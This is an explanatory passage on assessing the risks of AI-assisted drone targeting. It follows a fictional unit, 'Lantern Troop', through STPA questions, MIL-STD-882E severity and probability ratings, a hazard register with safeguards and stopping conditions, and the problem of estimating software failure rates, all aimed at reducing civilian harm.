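Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that assessors should define an AI system's operating envelope before they rate its risks, because nobody can assess a general-purpose system for every possible use. Lantern Troop's supplier tested the software on dry roads in daylight. The commander's envelope also requires one rested analyst with no more than 80 alerts per shift, a current list of protected sites and an unjammed link.

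The commander can now go through the envelope and ask what would take the unit outside it. Snow could cover the road. The enemy could jam the link or put out decoys. Heavy traffic could triple the alerts, a tired analyst could hand over to a new one, the list could go out of date, and the supplier could change the software. The commander could find more risks using CNA's 565 questions, but these are enough to begin with.

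### Questions for each exchange

STPA asks whether an order could be missing, wrong, mistimed, or stopped too soon or continued too long. The commander's two messages to the battery give these answers:

| Problem | Request to fire | Order to cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | An enemy lorry leaves because the commander never asks | The request stands after a school bus pulls in |
| Wrong | The commander asks for fire on a farm lorry | The commander cancels a different request |
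| Mistimed | The request arrives after the lorry has left | The order arrives after the battery has fired |
| Too short or too long | The request stays open after the video freezes | The battery's next shift treats the request as live again |

Leveson and Thomas ask about duration only for continuous actions, such as braking. But the duration of a request to fire matters too, because the request remains valid until someone cancels it, even though it looks like a single act.

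These questions suit any order, but they don't cover the particular ways AI output can mislead people. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) represents the person and the machine as two loops. Each observes, orients itself, decides and acts, possibly at a very different speed from the other. Lantern Troop's software completes its loop several times a second, while the analyst takes about six minutes. Larwood and colleagues ask about six properties wherever output passes from the machine's loop to the person's.

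| Property | Question about the alerts | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often are they right on this road? | About 22 in 80 |
| Bias | Do the wrong ones have a pattern? | Milk tankers often become fuel tankers |
| Variability | Does the same video always produce the same label? | Yes |
| Stability | Can a small change reverse the label? | Yes, when a lorry drives into shade |
| Uncertainty | Does the software's confidence reach the person deciding? | No, the commander's form has no space for it |
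| Robustness | Does performance fall gradually near the edge of the envelope? | Nobody has tested it in snow |

The missing space on the form is easy to fix, and nobody would have found it by testing the software.

Larwood and colleagues also ask whether people use the output as its designers intended. In their fictional example, an air traffic controller can't understand a system's recommendations in time, and may start to ignore them all or follow them anyway. Lantern Troop's analyst could do either if labels keep changing in the shade. The method is a good source of questions, but Larwood and colleagues report no trial of it, so nobody knows how many real failures it would catch.

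### One row in full: ten minutes without a picture

At 14.10 the analyst confirms an enemy lorry in the lay-by, and the commander asks the battery to fire. At 14.12, before the battery is ready, the drone loses its link. It circles, as its lost-link settings require, and the link returns at 14.22.

**Causes.** In the last step of STPA, the assessor explains how the bad outcome could come about. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, offers a more formal procedure for this step because newcomers may get stuck on it. Leveson and Thomas ask why someone might give a harmful order or omit a necessary one, and also why a good order might have no effect. Lantern Troop's commander finds three possibilities:

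- The commander doesn't cancel the request because the map still shows the lorry in the lay-by. The map keeps the last known position and doesn't show its age.
- The commander does cancel, but the jammer that cut the drone's link also blocks the radio to the battery.
- When the link returns, the drone sends ten minutes of stored alerts. The analyst's screen sorts them by time of arrival, so a position from 14.13 looks new at 14.22.

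Nothing has broken in the last case. The drone stores alerts so that none are lost, and the screen puts new arrivals at the top.

**Consequences.** In ten minutes, a lorry at 40 km/h can travel almost 7 km and a person can walk about 800 metres. The enemy lorry may have gone, and the school bus may be standing in its place. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a hazard analysis for a drone that inspects underground mines. If that drone lost signal, it could hit something or cause a fire, so the engineers concentrated on bringing it back. Lantern Troop's drone can circle harmlessly for ten minutes, but people on the ground can meanwhile act on its last report, which may be out of date.

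The commander rates the row with the American system safety standard. The current edition is MIL-STD-882E with Change 1, dated 27 September 2023. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists it as active, and the Department of the Air Force's supplement to its safety rules, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), still cites edition E. DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) reports that a Pentagon working group found 62 gaps in the standard, but that the Air Force will prepare an edition F only if senior officials approve one. The Department of Defense's *System Safety Engineering* page lists updating the standard among the group's tasks.

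Change 1 added civilian harm to the standard. The definition covers dead and injured civilians, damage to civilian objects and, as far as practicable, damage to the services civilians depend on (Hales, 2023, *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*). The Pentagon wanted safety reviews of future weapons to consider features such as a way to abort after launch.

The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012) has four levels of severity: catastrophic, critical, marginal and negligible. A hazard that could kill someone is catastrophic. The probability levels are frequent, probable, occasional, remote and improbable, with a separate level for hazards that engineers have eliminated. A table combines severity and probability to rate a risk as high, serious, medium or low.

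The severity of this row is clear. To estimate its probability, the commander multiplies four factors, each with a low and a high estimate. The estimates assume the unit has no safeguard yet.

| Factor | Low | High | Basis (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute losses per month | 2 | 8 | Radio log, 12 in three months |
| Share that happen while a request is open | 5% | 50% | Log suggests 7%, but see below |
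| Share in which the battery still fires | 10% | 50% | Guess |
| Share in which someone else is now there | 5% | 40% | Guess, after watching video of the lay-by |
| Wrong strikes in six months | 0.003 | 4.8 | The four factors multiplied, times six |

The estimate from the log is 7%, because requests are open for only about 50 minutes of each 12-hour shift. But the enemy has good reason to jam the drone while its own lorries are moving, which is also when the commander asks for fire. The high estimate has to allow for this overlap.

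The two totals differ by a factor of 1,600 but are still useful for deciding what to do. The low total fits the standard's description of "remote", which makes the row a serious risk, and the high total fits "probable", which makes it a high risk. In either case, a representative of the people who will use the system must agree before anyone accepts the risk. The commander therefore knows enough to demand a safeguard. The high total is pessimistic, because all four factors are unlikely to be at their worst together.

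The Department of Defense ranks safeguards by how well they tend to work. The best option is to eliminate the hazard through design, and the second is to change the design so that harm is less likely or less severe. Engineered devices rank third, warnings fourth, and procedures, training and protective equipment last. Those last measures should not be the only safeguard against a possible death.

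Lantern Troop could remove the hazard by never requesting fire based on the drone's video, but then more enemy supplies would get through. The commander instead chooses a device that cancels a request unless the battery's console receives a signal at least once a minute that the video is live. This also deals with the blocked radio, because the battery now stops if it receives nothing, where before it would have carried on. As a warning, the map shows the age of each position, and the analyst's screen sorts alerts by the time the drone recorded them.

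Even with the one-minute limit, if a shell takes 30 seconds to arrive, the last live picture could be 90 seconds old on impact. A person can walk about 125 metres in that time and a bus at 40 km/h can travel a kilometre. Before confirming a target, the analyst therefore has to check 150 metres around it and a kilometre of road in each direction.

The device also lets the enemy stop any strike by jamming the drone for a minute. The commander accepts this drawback and notes it beside the third loss.

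**Owner and stopping condition.** The battery's fire control officer owns the safeguard because the console belongs to the battery, and the software supplier owns the change to the screen. Lantern Troop stops asking for fire whenever its picture is more than a minute old. When the link returns, the old request remains cancelled, and the analyst has to confirm the target again from live video.

### The finished register

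The commander works through seven more conditions in the same way. One of them, a swapped track number, came from following a single alert through the sketch. The software gives each vehicle a number, and it may swap the numbers of two lorries that pass under trees together.

| | Condition | How someone could be harmed | People at risk | Likelihood in six months | Evidence (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
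| 1 | Link lost for ten minutes | The battery fires on an old position | A busload | Remote to probable | Radio log, two guesses |
| 2 | Snow | The software flags farm lorries and the analyst agrees | 1–3 | Occasional to probable | Weather records, no test in snow |
| 3 | Decoys | The battery fires at a wooden lorry beside the farmhouse | A family | Not rated | None |
| 4 | Outdated list of protected sites | A clinic that has moved is not on the list | Dozens | Remote to occasional | 2 errors in 40 entries checked |
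| 5 | Alerts triple | The analyst confirms a farm lorry in haste | 1–3 | Occasional to probable | Alert log, catch rate unknown at this pace |
| 6 | Shift handover | The new analyst confirms a lorry that the last one rejected | 1–3 | Remote to occasional | 3 near misses in 180 handovers |
| 7 | Overnight software update | The new version mislabels a type of lorry that the old one knew | 1–3 each time | Remote to probable | None for this version |
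| 8 | Track numbers swapped | A confirmation moves to the wrong lorry | 1–3 | Remote to occasional | 1 swap in 60 test runs |

Every row counts as catastrophic under the standard because each could kill someone, so the severity levels can't help the commander decide which row to deal with first. A strike on one driver and a strike on a full clinic get the same grade, so the commander added a column for the number of people at risk.

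| | Safeguard | Owner | Stop asking for fire when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requests lapse without live video | Battery's fire control officer | The picture is over a minute old |
| 2 | The analyst searches the video without labels | Lantern Troop's commander | Snow covers the road and the software has not passed a local test |
| 3 | A second source must show that the vehicle is real | Intelligence officer | Troops have found a decoy and there is no second source |
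| 4 | Weekly check with local health and school offices | Brigade's civilian protection officer | The list is over seven days old |
| 5 | A second analyst joins the shift | Operations officer | An analyst gets more than ten alerts an hour |
| 6 | Rejections stay attached to the vehicle, and shifts overlap by 15 minutes | Senior analyst | The two analysts disagree about an open case |
| 7 | Fifty test pictures before take-off, with the old version ready | Technical sergeant | A test label changes and nobody can explain why |
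| 8 | A confirmation lapses when the vehicle goes out of sight | Software supplier | The vehicle has been hidden since the analyst confirmed it |

A stopping condition ends only the requests for fire. The drone can keep watching and the commander can still send a patrol.

The limit is ten alerts an hour because each alert takes the analyst six minutes. Eighty alerts take eight hours of a 12-hour shift. If alerts triple to 240, they would take 24 hours. The analyst can handle at most 120 in a shift, and only without a break.

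Headquarters is responsible for the outdated list because a drone unit has no staff to maintain one. *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) includes managing no-strike lists among the jobs that engineers can improve with better databases and automation. Automation would quickly copy a correction to every unit, but someone would still have to find out that the clinic has moved.

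Nagy and Miller describe how an update can go wrong without anyone noticing. A ship's crew downloads new training data for a weapon over a poor connection, which drops several times. The codes that should confirm a complete download are misplaced, so the crew thinks it has a good copy. Lantern Troop could have the same problem, but it can check an update directly with its test pictures. Fifty pictures would almost certainly reveal a fault that affects one picture in ten, but they would have about a 60% chance of missing one that affects one in a hundred. The test is useful only if the technical sergeant has the authority to refuse an update.

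### The objection that nobody can estimate the probabilities

Khlaaf makes the main argument against the likelihood column. Hardware parts wear out or break at random, so engineers can count failures and calculate a rate. Software fails systematically, meaning that the same fault produces the same failure whenever the same conditions return, and only a design change removes the fault. Machine learning makes the problem harder because the design determines how a model learns but not what it learns. Khlaaf therefore calls estimating failure probabilities for AI systems an open problem. Leveson and Thomas similarly argue that neither software nor people fail randomly in the way these calculations assume.

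They are right that a single failure rate for Lantern Troop's software would be meaningless. Testing couldn't establish one either. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ *n*. To show that a failure is "improbable", which generally means a chance of less than one in a million, the unit would need about three million tests without a failure. At one test every ten minutes, day and night, that would take 57 years, and the supplier would have replaced the software long before then.

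People tend to fill in the likelihood column anyway. Khlaaf's own illustration rates biased output from a language model as "occasional", with no data to support the rating. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021), a student project at the US Naval Postgraduate School, sorts AI failures in air defence into low, moderate and high risks. Broad grades avoid false precision, but a reader can't tell whether a "moderate" is based on extensive testing or an informal discussion. Lantern Troop's register therefore has a column for evidence beside the one for likelihood.

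The Department of Defense accepts that the probability of a software failure "cannot be based on historical data". Under its standard, engineers rate software by how severe the harm could be and how much control the software has. If the software could kill someone and no independent safeguard can step in, they must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. If the system has several independent safeguards, they can skip the code analysis.

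This avoids guessing, but it can reward the wrong change. Nagy and Miller point out that reviewing the code of a learned model is impractical, and suggest involving a person so that the software gets a lower rating and no longer needs the review. That makes sense if the person can catch the software's mistakes. Lantern Troop's analyst looks at the same video as the software, so both will make some of the same mistakes. Adding the analyst could therefore lower the rating much more than it lowers the risk.

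**Ranges.** Software fails systematically rather than at random, so the unit can estimate how often the conditions for a failure arise. Weather records might show between 5 and 25 days of snow in six months. The unit can then test the software in snow to see how often it fails on such days.

A range also helps the unit decide which evidence to collect next. For the lost link, the unit can rehearse the new safeguard. If the request lapses correctly in each of 20 rehearsals, the failure rate could still be around 14%, and the high estimate falls from 4.8 wrong strikes to 1.3. After 300 successful rehearsals, which take five hours at a minute each, the failure rate is probably below 1%, and the high estimate falls to about 0.1. These rehearsals test the console but not what a commander does when nearby troops are under fire and asking for help.

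Two errors in a sample of 40 entries suggest that 5% of the protected-sites list is wrong, but because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 17%. In a list of 400 sites, that is between 2 and 68 errors, and even 2 are enough to justify the weekly check.

**Severity.** When the likelihood of a harm is unknown, the commander can still compare how bad it would be with the drawbacks of preventing it. Nobody knows how often the enemy will place a decoy beside the farmhouse, but a strike there could kill a family, while asking for a second source would take perhaps ten minutes and occasionally mean missing a lorry.

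**Tests at the edge of the operating envelope.** The unit should test the software where it expects trouble to begin, for example by flying the drone over vehicles the unit has already identified on a dry road, in slush and in full snow. Suppose the software wrongly flags 5% of civilian vehicles on the dry road, 7% in slush and 18% in full snow. Because errors rise steeply between slush and full snow, the commander could sensibly stop relying on the labels once there is slush. The tests have to include real flights. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm for clearing space debris that seemed to meet its requirements in simulation, until tests on physical hardware revealed gaps.

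**Incident records.** Nobody in Lantern Troop has killed a civilian, so the unit can learn little about the risk by counting deaths. It can count the events that come before a death, such as lost links and wrong confirmations that someone caught in time. It also has to record how many opportunities there were for each event, because three near misses in 180 handovers is a much lower rate than three in ten. Records can also show that an expert's calculation was wrong. Leveson and Thomas cite an aircraft battery whose maker expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

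Near misses get into the log only if someone notices them. A wrong confirmation that nobody questioned looks just like a correct one, so a log with few near misses could mean that the unit is working well or that it isn't paying enough attention.

### What remains guesswork

How often the unit faces decoys and jamming depends on the enemy, who watches what works. If wooden lorries draw fire in March, the enemy will use more of them in April, and an estimate based on March's records will be too low. The unit also can't know how the next version of the software will behave, because the supplier hasn't trained it yet.

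Combinations of risks are harder still to assess. Nagy and Miller multiply 31 causes of AI failure by 15 weapon functions to get 465 cases, without counting any that happen together. Lantern Troop's eight rows make 28 pairs. Some pairs are much more likely than you would expect from their separate ratings, because one condition causes the other. If snow raises wrong flags from 5% to 18%, the analyst gets about 234 alerts instead of 80, so the first snowy morning also nearly triples the workload. The second analyst, who is the safeguard for extra alerts, would then be searching the video without labels, which is much slower.

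The commander can rehearse that morning and perhaps three or four other pairs, but not all 28, and has to guess which ones to choose. In the register, the unit can at least label each guess as a guess and record who made it and the date when the unit will check it again.
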